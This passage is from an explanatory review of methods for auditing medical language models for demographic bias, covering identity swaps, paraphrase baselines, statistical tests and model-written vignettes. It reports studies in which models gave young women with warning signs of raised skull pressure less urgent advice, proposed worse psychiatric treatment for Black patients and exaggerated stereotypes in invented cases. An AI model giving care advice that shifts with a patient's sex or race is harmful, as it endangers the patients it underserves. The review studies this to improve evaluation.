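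With ten repeats per question and intervals this narrow, chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. The two studies share some authors, the number of identities and the unlabelled control, so those can't explain it either. The remaining possible explanations are the complaint and the choice of models. Anxiety is a common cause of dizziness, so the models may have already suggested a referral for many unlabelled patients, which would leave room for a label to lower the rate. This is a guess, but it would fit Tessler and colleagues' finding that the differences were largest when the diagnosis was unclear and shrank when the case gave more diagnostic detail.

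### Urgency

Urgency is the answer with the most direct consequences, and the open-model audit found much larger changes in it than the Mount Sinai team had. This table shows how often a line about race or language changed the level, for the 352 real records and for 245 textbook-style cases from outside the hospital:

| Model | Real records | Textbook-style cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained further on triage | 5% | 4% |
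| MedLLaMA2-7B | 11% | 3% |
| MedGemma-4B-IT | 13% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 23% | 11% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 40% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% | 27% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | 72% | 75% |

The prompt had told every model to ignore race, language, insurance, housing and other such details. Neither size nor medical training made the models steadier. The larger versions of MedGemma, Google's family of medical models, ranked near the bottom. Most models changed their answers less on the textbook-style cases, which is a reason to distrust audits that use only such cases. A five-level scale also gives a model more chances to change its answer than the Mount Sinai choice between "urgent" and "non-urgent".

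These percentages count every change, including those that followed adding "White" or "English". With Qwen2.5-7B, "White" changed 15.9% of answers, "Hispanic" 15.6%, "Asian" 17.9% and "Non-Hispanic Black" 19.0%. Most of the effect came from adding any line at all. The effect of language differed more between groups. If the child's family needed an interpreter, the model raised the urgency in 17.1% of cases and lowered it in 8.8%, while for English speakers it raised the urgency in 4.8% and lowered it in 14.2%.

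The version that Aljohani and colleagues trained on triage changed its answers far less, but it still tended to rate children from well-off areas as less urgent. Mentioning a low-deprivation neighbourhood lowered the urgency rating in 5.1% of cases, compared with 1.1% for a high-deprivation one. The model learned from urgency levels assigned by the hospital's nurses, so it may also have learned some of their habits.

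Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, found the largest single difference in urgency, with a much smaller test. The patient has had a constant headache for two weeks that painkillers don't help, with blurred vision, nausea most mornings and spots before the eyes. These are warning signs of raised pressure in the skull. Wong sent the message 30 times to each of three models for each kind of patient, at a temperature of 0.3, which makes 630 answers. The table gives the share that recommended the emergency room:

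| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The difference between men and women is statistically significant at age 25 for all three models (p = 0.011 for Gemini and below 0.001 for the others) but disappears at 65.

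Wong's explanation is that the models gave young women a different diagnosis. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) is raised pressure around the brain with no visible cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men, and most of the women affected are of childbearing age. Gemini diagnosed it in every woman aged 25 or 38, but in only 27% of men aged 38 and in no one aged 65. Doctors often manage IIH through outpatient appointments, so the diagnosis could make an appointment seem enough. But IIH can cause permanent sight loss, and Wong argues that these symptoms need urgent assessment whatever the cause. If so, a patient's sex may reasonably affect the diagnosis but should not affect how urgently they are assessed.

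The explanation is plausible and fits the difference disappearing with age, but the data don't fully support it. Gemini mentioned a possible mass or tumour in 87% of its answers to the younger women, yet sent none of them to the emergency room. Claude diagnosed IIH in 87% of 38-year-old women and sent all of them to the emergency room. A simple check would be to ask for the level of urgency before the diagnosis, so that the model could not base the urgency on the diagnosis it had given.

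Another reason for caution is that the 30 runs repeat one message, so they give strong evidence about that message but little about headaches in general. No clinician judged the answers, and many of the "doctor appointment" answers for women also called for urgent assessment. The test also used the companies' cheaper models, although Wong chose them because symptom checkers are likely to use them. Still, the 90-point gap with Claude is too large to dismiss, and a young woman who waited three weeks for an appointment could lose her sight.

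### Scans and pain relief

The evidence on scans conflicts as well. The 2025 Mount Sinai study found more advanced imaging for high-income patients. In the 2024 preprint, the effect was significant but modest, and the largest increase it highlights was 7.4%, for high-income patients with Qwen2 72B. But in the dizziness study, low-income patients got more brain scans, by 4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 5.8).

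The newsletter AI-Rx describes a test in which ten models gave 3.4 million answers about 1,000 cases of acute pain, half of them in cancer patients. The models recommended more or stronger opioids for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients, and also rated these groups as being at high risk of addiction. Patients with low incomes or no job got higher risk ratings too, but fewer opioids, a combination of results that makes no clinical sense. The recommendations for Black patients are also the opposite of what one would expect if the models had simply copied doctors' undertreatment of them. The results fit poorly with *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, in which Qwen suggested less pain medication for women. However, the AI-Rx account is second-hand, which makes it weak evidence.

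*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* gave almost every model perfect marks for lack of demographic bias, but its method could miss unequal treatment. Its questions weren't written to provoke bias, and an automatic marker scored each answer alone without comparing answers for different patient identities, so it could not have detected the headache problem. The marker also took marks off Gemini 2.5 Pro for mentioning a patient's African descent in a clinically sound diagnosis.

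*Large language models to identify social determinants of health* is an older study of a simpler task, finding mentions of circumstances such as employment and transport problems in medical notes. Adding race or sex to a sentence changed ChatGPT's classification in 21.5% of pairs, and that of a smaller model trained for the task in 14.3%. The only significant difference between groups was that ChatGPT changed its answer more often for women than for men. As with "White" and "English" in the triage audit, adding a label changed answers largely regardless of which group it named.

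### Descriptions written to mislead

The FairMedQA benchmark is based on 801 MedQA exam questions, which were first stripped of the patient's race, sex and income. Language models then wrote six versions of each question, one each for a patient who is Black, white, female, male, low-income or high-income, for a total of 4,806 rewritten questions (*Replication Package for Creating the FairMedQA Benchmark*, 2026).

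The new versions contain far more than a label for the patient's group. One model writes a three-sentence social background that names the group. It is instructed to make the background either "favorable", so that the model under test is more likely to answer correctly, or "unfavorable", so that it is more likely to answer incorrectly, without changing the medical facts or giving away the answer. A second model works the background into the case, and a third, GPT-4o-mini, tries to answer the question. If the background doesn't have the intended effect, the first model gets feedback and tries again, up to three times. People then review the results.

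Across 12 models, the gaps in accuracy between paired groups ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points. In an earlier round with five models, GPT-4.1 had the smallest gaps (14.9 points for race, 10.9 for sex and 13.2 for income) and Qwen-Max had the largest (29.1, 28.1 and 24.7). These are large gaps for questions on which the best models otherwise score about 96%, according to Vals AI's *MedQA* ranking of April 2026.

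It is much less clear that the gaps measure bias against a group. One question describes a 67-year-old man with bladder cancer whose chemotherapy has damaged his hearing, and asks how the drug responsible, cisplatin, attacks the cancer. In the favourable version, he is white, lives in an affluent suburb and goes to a nationally known cancer centre. In the unfavourable version, he is Black, is confused about his treatment and could not get "certain standard regimens" because of his insurance. GPT-4o answered correctly for the white patient and incorrectly for the Black patient. But the remark about regimens is a misleading hint about which drug he received, and GPT-4o might have made the same mistake for a white patient with the same insurance trouble.

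To separate the two effects, the designers would need to give the misleading background to patients of both races. One clue is that removing the patient's identity from the original exam questions made no significant difference to any model's answers in the five-model round. Problems appeared only when the stories were added. FairMedQA therefore works best as a test of whether social detail makes a model's medical answers less accurate. That is a real danger in practice because patients' notes are full of such detail, but a 15-point accuracy gap on FairMedQA does not mean that a model is 15 points less accurate for Black patients.

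### Why the results disagree

How much an identity label changes a model's answer seems to depend mostly on the task. Labels had their largest effects when the case left the answer open, as with mental-health referrals for patients whose notes gave no psychiatric history, and smaller effects when the symptoms made the answer clear. A model can also recommend an assessment without having to reject another answer. An audit will probably find little bias if it covers only clear emergencies and a lot if it covers only optional referrals.

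Models differ nearly as much. For a 38-year-old with the same headache, Claude treated men and women alike, while Gemini recommended the emergency room for a third of the men and none of the women. On mental-health assessment in the 2024 preprint, Qwen2 72B was more than ten times as sensitive to labels as Gemma 2 9B. A hospital will use only one or two models, but several of these studies average nine or twelve into one figure, which hides these differences.

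The wording of the attribute also matters. "A 25-year-old woman" is ordinary medical prose. A separate line headed "additional patient context" makes what follows seem relevant, even if the prompt says to ignore it. Three sentences about an unlucky life may add facts beyond the attribute itself. A real patient may reveal the same attributes only through a name or a way of writing, and none of these tests covers that.

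Some published claims are weaker than they appear because most of the studies compare each group with a patient who has no stated identity. In the 2024 preprint, Omar and colleagues list five cases in which two physicians saw no need for a mental-health assessment and at least five of the nine models recommended one only when the patient's identity was stated. In one case, a 45-year-old had back pain after lifting a heavy box. The models recommended an assessment when the note described the patient as gay, bisexual, non-binary or transgender, but also when it described the patient as heterosexual. The same happened in four of the five cases. Part of the effect apparently came from mentioning sexuality at all in a note about back pain, where it might also seem out of place to a human reader.

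In the headache test, Gemini recommended the emergency room for 17% of 38-year-old patients of unstated sex, 33% of men and no women. Taking the rate for unstated sex as the reference, men and women differed from it by the same amount in opposite directions. With GPT-5.4-mini the reference was 100%, and both sexes fell below it. Whether men get too much care or women too little depends on which recommendation is right, and only a clinician's judgement of the case can determine that, not a comparison with patients of unstated sex.

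An auditor should compare labelled groups with each other ("Black" with "white", "gay" with "heterosexual") as well as with the neutral case, and should have clinicians decide the right answer beforehand. Rewording a case with a paraphrase of the same length may change the answers at least as much as switching the label does, so a good test also measures the effect of paraphrasing and uses enough cases to tell the two effects apart.

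## Telling bias from ordinary sensitivity to wording

Language models often change their answers after harmless edits, such as replacing "somewhat" with "fairly". An auditor has to know how often harmless rewording changes an answer before attributing a change to a patient's sex or race.

Many audits don't compare demographic edits with harmless ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added openings such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to 150 MedQA questions and compared six models' answers with their answers to the unedited questions. Of 5,400 answers, 20.3% changed. Without a harmless edit for comparison, the study can't show how many of these changes were due to race or sex. Some probably came from clumsy text, since the researchers also added the opening to a question about interpreting a study's statistics, and it could put a 45-year-old into a case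 about a newborn. They call the method a stress test, not a clean causal experiment.

### The paraphrase baseline

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, propose comparing every identity swap with a paraphrase of the same size. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Count the tokens that the swap changes, as a share of the whole text.
2. Have another model reword the original, keeping its meaning and changing about the same share of tokens. The team used GPT-5.2 and allowed it up to 50 attempts per case.
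3. Give the model under test the original, the swapped version and the paraphrase.
4. Test statistically whether the swap changes the output more than the paraphrase does.

In one case, a 28-year-old woman writes that her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her sex changes one of 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changes one, describing the ache as "fairly intense" instead of "somewhat intense".

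Matching the size of the edits matters because larger edits change the model's answer more often. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, changed its answer on whether the patient could manage at home in 6% of cases when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when they changed 60%. An auditor who compared a one-word swap with a full rewrite could therefore miss a real bias.

The team first tried the method on 919 MedQA diagnosis questions in which sex should not matter. They used two smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model:

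| Model | Flips after sex swap | Flips after paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

Changing the patient's sex changed 14.9% of the smaller model's diagnoses, but the paraphrases show that almost any small edit would have had a similar effect. The larger model did react to sex specifically. Changing the patient's sex changed 7.4% of its diagnoses, which is 1.4 percentage points more than paraphrasing did.

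A woman who gets worse advice than an otherwise identical man has been treated unequally, even if replacing a word with a synonym would have had the same effect. A model this unstable is a poor source of medical advice for anyone. But if the advice is worse for the woman as often as it is for the man, women as a group are not disadvantaged, and the remedy is to make the model more stable rather than to correct for sex.

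### Two earlier findings, tested again

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares how models and people react to details that should not matter. The team took 100 cases, half of them GPT-4's summaries of cancer patients and half health questions from Reddit, and swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or made the message sound unsure ("maybe", "I think") or more colourful ("wow", "really"). They turned another 100 cases into simulated conversations and summaries. Four models and 36 medical students then answered yes or no to whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed a test, referral or other resource. The team concluded that gender and style affected the models more than the students, while the change of format affected the students more.

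For gender and style, they measured stability by mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original case reveals about the answer to the edited one:

MI = Σ P(a, b) · ln[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here a is the answer to the original, b is the answer to the edited version, and the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. This number also depends on how varied the answers are. A model that gives the same answer to both versions of every case scores 0.69 if it answers "yes" to half the cases, but only 0.06 if it answers "yes" to 99 out of 100. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended more resources, so they could not have scored high on those questions. This may explain part of the gap between models and students.

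When Yang and colleagues compared the effects of their edits with those of paraphrases, most of the effects on models disappeared. They ran two Llama 3.1 models on the same 100 cases, with four kinds of edit, three questions and five statistical measures, giving 120 tests. Only five were significant, all for colourful language with the smaller model. Colourful language flipped that model's answer about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on either model.

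Yang and colleagues also asked each unedited question ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than chance did, but 12 of those 14 effects no longer stood out when compared with the effects of paraphrasing. Repeated sampling is still worth doing, but it is a weaker comparison and does not replace a paraphrase baseline.

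The re-analysis is stronger on gender than on style. For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases matched the target size. But a colourful rewrite can be several times as long as the original message, and most paraphrases meant to match the largest edits were too small. Smaller edits cause fewer flips, so the comparison made style look more influential than it should have. The null results for style are therefore more convincing, and the one positive result is less so. The re-analysis also included no human readers, so it did not test whether models are easier to sway than people.

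*Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021) is an older test of bias in pain relief. It uses 50 cases in which the patient should get an opioid, and gives each patient one of eight combinations of race and gender, with a name to match. It then measures the probability that GPT-2 or GPT-3 would refuse the opioid. GPT-3's average probability of refusal ranged from 24.8% for white men to 26.6% for Black women, a small but statistically significant difference. GPT-2 mostly disadvantaged Asian men.

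Yang and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment and found significant differences in five of the 28 possible pairs of groups, compared with seven in the original study. In four of those five, paraphrasing one group's cases also had a significant effect. They take this as a sign that much of the apparent racial bias was sensitivity to wording. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because two significant effects can differ in size. The fifth pair, where paraphrasing had no significant effect, also had the largest gap, with GPT-2 being 2.9 percentage points more likely to refuse Asian men than Hispanic men.

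A more direct test found no effect of race larger than the effect of paraphrasing in GPT-2 or in two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. However, it compared only Black and Asian men with white men, which left out the pairs with the largest gaps. GPT-2's bias against Asian men may be partly real. The null results for the Qwen models matter more because no hospital would use GPT-2.

### Can the method find a bias that exists?

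To check that their method did not explain away every effect, Yang and colleagues ran a positive control. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the two Llama models, "Is this patient male?" The answer should change, and it did in 87% of cases with the smaller model and 96% with the larger one, while paraphrases changed almost nothing. They also ran a negative control, asking the same question after adding one year to the patient's age. With the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no effect and the fifth was borderline (p = 0.046). The larger model showed little effect on any of them.

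Those checks are easy to pass. A harder one asked models to choose the profession of the person described in each of 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. People often associate professors with men and nurses with women, so a small bias was likely. Swapping the gender made Qwen3-32B change its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but more sensitive measures found a clear tendency to choose "professor" less readily for women.

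### Shifts too small to flip an answer

The flip rate measures only how often the top answer changes. Suppose a model gives "emergency" a probability of 90% for a man and 60% for a woman with the same symptoms. "Emergency" is the top answer in both cases, so the flip rate is zero. But if the model sampled its answer at a temperature of 1, it would answer something other than "emergency" for one in ten men and four in ten women.

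Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the distance between two such sets of probabilities. If P is the model's probabilities before the edit and Q those after it, and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k) / M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k) / M(k)]

where k runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the two versions have no answers in common. In the example, M is 75% "emergency" and 25% other answers, and the JSD is 0.09. To test for bias, the auditor calculates the JSD for the identity swap and for the paraphrase in every case, subtracts the second from the first, and checks whether the average difference is above zero.

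JSD gives the size of a shift but not its direction. For direction, Yang and colleagues use a regression. They express each probability p as log-odds, y = ln[p / (1 − p)], and fit

y(swapped) − y(paraphrased) = β · d + error

Here d is +1 if the swap turned a man into a woman and −1 if it turned a woman into a man. Random effects of wording raise y in some cases and lower it in others, so they tend to cancel out, leaving β as an estimate of any consistent effect of sex. In the biographies, β for "professor" was about −0.5. That would lower a probability of 50% to 38%, but most of the model's probabilities were so far from 50% that such a shift rarely changed its answer.

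The two measures complement each other. If a model rates chest pain as less urgent in women than in men, but stomach pain as more urgent, the effects can cancel in the regression but will still raise the JSD. Both measures need token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

The null results in this work do not rule out bias. A paraphrase can change the meaning of a medical case, for example by making the patient sound less reliable, which inflates the baseline and can hide a real bias. The medical datasets were also small, with 100 cases in MedPerturb and 50 in Q-Pain, and the models were well behind current ones. The results show only that any effect of gender or race did not stand out from the effect of rewording in the models tested.

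### Counting the direction of the flips

An auditor who sees only the answers can still test for direction. Take an invented example with 1,000 cases about men. The auditor changes each man to a woman, separately paraphrases each case by the same amount, and records how the urgency changes:

| Edit | Flips | To less urgent care | To more urgent care | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man to woman | 150 | 110 | 40 | 32.7 |
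| Paraphrase | 141 | 72 | 69 | 0.06 |

The flip rates, 15.0% and 14.1%, look alike, and an auditor who stopped there would find no bias. McNemar's test ignores the cases that did not change and checks whether the flips lean one way. If b answers moved towards less urgent care and c towards more urgent care, then

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The test statistic is 70² / 150 = 32.7 for the sex swap and 3² / 141 = 0.06 for the paraphrase. If flips were equally likely in both directions, a value above 3.84 would occur 5% of the time, and one as high as 32.7 about once in 100 million. Per 1,000, 70 more women than men get less urgent advice, a net shift of 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 9.4). Paraphrasing produces a net shift of 0.3 points.

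The same reasoning applies to the triage audit by Aljohani and colleagues, which had no paraphrase baseline. Mentions of stable housing and homelessness moved Qwen2.5-7B's answers in opposite directions, which a general sensitivity to added text would not easily explain.

McNemar's test can also miss bias, because biases in opposite directions for different complaints can cancel out. The test requires independent cases, so repeated runs of the same message count as one case.

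### How many cases, and how many comparisons

The number of cases an auditor needs depends on how small a bias matters and on how unstable the model is. If F is the flip rate and D the net shift to detect, the number of paired cases is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 · F / D²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional significance threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. With a flip rate of 15%, detecting a net shift of 7 percentage points takes about 240 cases, and detecting one of 2 points takes about 2,900. For a steadier model with a flip rate of 5%, detecting a 2-point shift takes about 980 cases. With 100 cases and a flip rate of 15%, the smallest shift that McNemar's test would reliably detect is about 11 points.

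Few audits report such a calculation. Omar and colleagues did in their 2024 preprint. They aimed to detect a "small" difference between groups, meaning 0.2 on a scale called Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

They calculated that they needed 252 cases per group and roughly doubled this to 500. The usual formula for two separate groups gives 393 cases per group for an h of 0.2 and 252 for an h of 0.25. The error did no harm, because 500 is enough for either.

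An h of 0.2 is called "small", but it is the difference between recommending something to 50% of patients and to 60%, which would change the advice for 100 patients in every 1,000. Detecting a difference between 50% and 52% would take about 9,800 cases per group if each group contained different cases. Omar and colleagues put the same cases in every group, which requires far fewer cases, but only if the statistical test uses the pairing, and their t-tests treated the groups as independent.

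Large audits also produce many chance findings. Nine models, 23 identities and four questions give 828 comparisons with the control. At a threshold of 0.05, about 41 would be significant even if identity had no effect. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's version is slightly less strict. With eight tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by 8, the next by 7, and so on, and keeps only the results before the first one that fails to stay below 0.05.

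Correcting for multiple comparisons can change the conclusion. In the preprint's pooled analysis, the higher urgency scores for Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients had a p-value of 0.02. Correcting for 23 identities lowers the significance threshold to 0.002, so those results would not be significant. The largest effects on mental-health assessment would still be significant, since their p-values were below 0.001.

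### Reading a result of "no significant effect"

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, gives medical guidance directly to the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 vignettes within days of the launch. Each vignette had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race (two options), the patient's sex (two options), whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care. The test collected one answer for each version, 960 in total.

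Half the vignettes had one correct level of urgency. In the other half, the borderline cases, doctors would accept either of two neighbouring levels. For the clear cases that needed urgent care, the team counted answers that were not urgent enough. For the borderline cases, it counted answers that differed from the baseline version. The table gives the odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

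| Factor | Not urgent enough, clear cases | Changed answer, borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising remark | 0.31 (0.07 to 1.30) | 11.7 (3.7 to 36.6) |
| Obstacle to care | 0.51 (0.13 to 1.95) | 1.63 (0.73 to 3.64) |
| Black patient | 1.96 (0.51 to 7.53) | 0.61 (0.27 to 1.36) |
| Woman | 1.96 (0.51 to 7.53) | 1.38 (0.63 to 3.06) |

Only the minimising remark had a significant effect, and only in borderline cases. This does not show that the system treats Black and white patients alike. In the clear cases, its advice was not urgent enough in 19 of 112 answers for Black patients and 16 of 112 for white patients. The interval for the odds of insufficiently urgent advice for Black patients runs from half to more than seven times the odds for white patients, so the data are consistent with a system that favours Black patients, treats both groups equally, or often fails Black patients.

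The sample was also effectively smaller than it looks, because the 224 answers came from only 14 vignettes and most of the errors came from one illness, asthma. A reviewer objected that the system had not really faced 960 separate tests if most of the variations left its answer unchanged. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the wide interval reflected "sparse events rather than demonstrated equity". That is right, but in a revised discussion quoted in the same reply, they credit the system with "resistance to sociodemographic biases", which the intervals cannot support.

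To show that two groups get equal treatment, an auditor has to set the largest acceptable difference in advance, say 2 percentage points, and collect enough cases for the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall within that limit.

The evidence for an effect of the minimising remark is much stronger. With the remark, 32 of 240 borderline answers changed (13.3%), compared with 8 of 240 without it (3.3%). But the study had no paraphrase baseline, so some of the difference could come from adding any sentence. The sentence about obstacles to care is a partial check, because it also lengthened the message but had a much smaller effect.

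The direction of the effect is less clear than its size. The paper's abstract reports that most of the changes were towards less urgent care, but the count was 21 out of 40, about what chance would produce. So the remark made borderline answers less stable, but there is only weak evidence that it made them less urgent. Almost all the changed answers stayed within the range that doctors accepted.

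### When the test format changes the result

The study drew more attention for finding that ChatGPT Health did not send the patient to the emergency department in 33 of 64 answers (52%) about clear emergencies. In March 2026, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera argued in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the test's format had produced much of this result. The original prompt told the system to choose A, B, C or D, to use only the information in the message and not to ask questions, which are rules that real users rarely impose.

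They tested five models on 17 cases of their own and ran one asthma case 25 times in each format. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care:

| Model | Had to choose a letter | Could answer freely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

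Across all 17 cases, the improvement was much smaller: accuracy rose from 63.6% with the exam-style prompt to 70.1% with messages like those a patient might write. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the free answers, and both were also among the models tested. The team could not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia, so the replication does not show that the product would have done better in normal use.

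The title also overstates the finding, because the wording of the case mattered as well as the format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 versions of the original study's asthma prompts on two of the models, which still had to choose a letter. GPT-5.2, which had recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs of the team's own asthma case, now did so in all 16. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 25 of 25 to 7 of 16 and did worst on the versions containing the minimising remark. When the team removed the exam-style instructions from the original prompts, some models improved and others got worse.

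An auditor looking for demographic bias faces the same problem, since most identity-swap tests also make the model choose from a fixed list. A gap between groups may appear in one format but not another. The auditor should repeat a sample of the cases with several wordings and with free-text answers, and have clinicians judge the model's advice.

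## Finding biases that identity changes miss

Some biases need tests other than identity swaps, which do not cover patients whose identity shows only through their name, dialect or writing style. Swaps also miss stereotypes in the cases, explanations and summaries that a model writes, and misleading remarks that bias its answer regardless of who the patient is.

### Names, tone and typing errors

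To test an indirect cue, an auditor keeps the symptoms the same and changes only how the message conveys them. The new version might use a name common in one group, contain typing errors or sound less sure. The test also needs a name common in another group for comparison and a paraphrase as a baseline.

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) is probably the broadest medical test of this kind. It used 61 cancer cases and 147 Reddit health posts, all about problems where sex should not matter. Nine edits changed the patient's gender or the text's tone, spelling or layout. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered every version three times. Llama 3 8B then labelled whether each answer recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or getting a test or other resource.

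The table shows six of the edits. The figures are percentage points above what the team saw when it simply asked the unedited question again:

| Edit | Advice on managing at home changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hedged language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
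| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Overall accuracy on these cases did not change, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the increase in patients who were told they could stay at home when they should have sought medical care.

Most of this looks like general instability, as Gourabathina and colleagues themselves describe it. Typing in capitals is medically irrelevant, yet it had nearly as large an effect as swapping the patient's gender. The study also had no paraphrase baseline. In the related MedPerturb dataset, also by Gourabathina and colleagues, paraphrasing explained most of the similar effects, though colourful language stood out there too.

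Some of the instability differed between men and women. After the team inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Extra spaces carry no information about sex, so only comparing error rates by group could reveal this gap. But the team made 81 comparisons between men and women, across nine edits, three questions and three measures, and corrected for only nine, so a few of the gaps may be due to chance.

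The team also removed every mention of gender and asked each model to guess it. The gaps between people the model guessed were women and those it guessed were men were similar to the gaps between actual women and men. Deleting the word "woman" from a message may therefore not remove a bias against women.

In a second experiment, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases, some through simulated conversations. Seven of the edits lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. Most of the cases came from MedQA, so one possible reason is that the models had seen the original questions in training and any edit made the questions less familiar.

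It is unclear how far these results apply to real patients. Typing errors inserted by software differ from the mistakes of someone with limited English. Tone can also carry clinical information. A patient who says they "maybe" had chest pain is reporting something slightly different from one who says they had it, so some change in the advice may be reasonable.

There is less evidence on dialect in medicine. MIT News' *Study reveals AI chatbots can detect race* describes earlier work on mental-health support, in which chatbots could detect a writer's race from the text and racial bias made the replies less empathetic.

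### Implied and stated race in psychiatry

*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) compared an indirect cue to a patient's race with a direct one, using three versions of each of ten psychiatric cases. The first version gave no sign of race, the second used a name associated with Black Americans, and the third used the same name and also stated the patient's race (TechTarget, *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs*). The study tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and NewMes-15, a medical version of Llama 3 (Thompson, 2025, *AI Displays Racial Bias Evaluating Mental Health Cases*).

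In *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows*, Lutton (2025) describes a study in which a clinical psychologist and a social psychologist scored the models' outputs for bias from 0 to 3. The diagnoses barely changed, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the case implied or stated that the patient was Black. Most models scored 2 or more on treatment for schizophrenia and anxiety. When race was stated, ChatGPT and NewMes-15 left out medication for a patient with ADHD, and Claude suggested guardianship, in which another person makes legal decisions for the patient, in a case of depression. Claude did not suggest guardianship when only the name implied the patient's race.

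These examples are alarming but weak evidence. The psychologists scored 120 outputs from four models on three versions of ten cases, so each model answered each version of a case only once. A model given the same text again might also have dropped the medication or added the guardianship. No version described a white patient or used a name associated with white Americans, so the study cannot separate the effect of a Black identity from the effect of mentioning race at all.

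The diagnoses may have stayed stable because the cases were clear. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten model configurations clear and ambiguous descriptions of anorexia, each with a stated identity. The models diagnosed anorexia nearly every time from the clear descriptions but only 24% of the time from the ambiguous ones. For the ambiguous descriptions, the odds of a diagnosis of major depression instead of anorexia were 6.1 times as high for Black patients as for white patients (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 7.2) and 9.6 times as high for Latino patients. But the test used only three clinical texts at each level of clarity, so the narrow intervals apply to those texts and not to eating disorders in general.

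An auditor with many versions of each case should also score the model case by case. *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (2026) does this with 300 cases, varying the patient's way of speaking and social situation. If each case has five versions and errors fall at random, a model that answers 90% of all versions correctly gets all five right in only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of cases.

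### Cases that a model writes itself

Some stereotypes appear when the model chooses the patient. The test is to ask for a typical case of a disease hundreds of times, count the patients from each group, and subtract the real share:

misrepresentation = share of the group in the model's cases − share of the group among real patients

If 60% of a model's HIV patients are Black and the real share is 40%, the misrepresentation is +20 percentage points.

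Zack, Lehman and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4 in a study published in 2024. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated it with two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They used 18 conditions and ten prompts, and ran each prompt 100 times, which gave 36,000 vignettes. They compare the models like this:

| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
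|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions with a racial group off by more than 20 points | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with sex off by more than 20 points | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Median misrepresentation of Black patients | +15 points | +44 points | +31 points |

The comparison with GPT-4 is not exact because its figures come from the original study, which used slightly different prompts. But the newer models were clearly no better on race, even though the new prompts specified a US population, which should have helped. Both models also exaggerated the share of whichever sex was more common among real patients.

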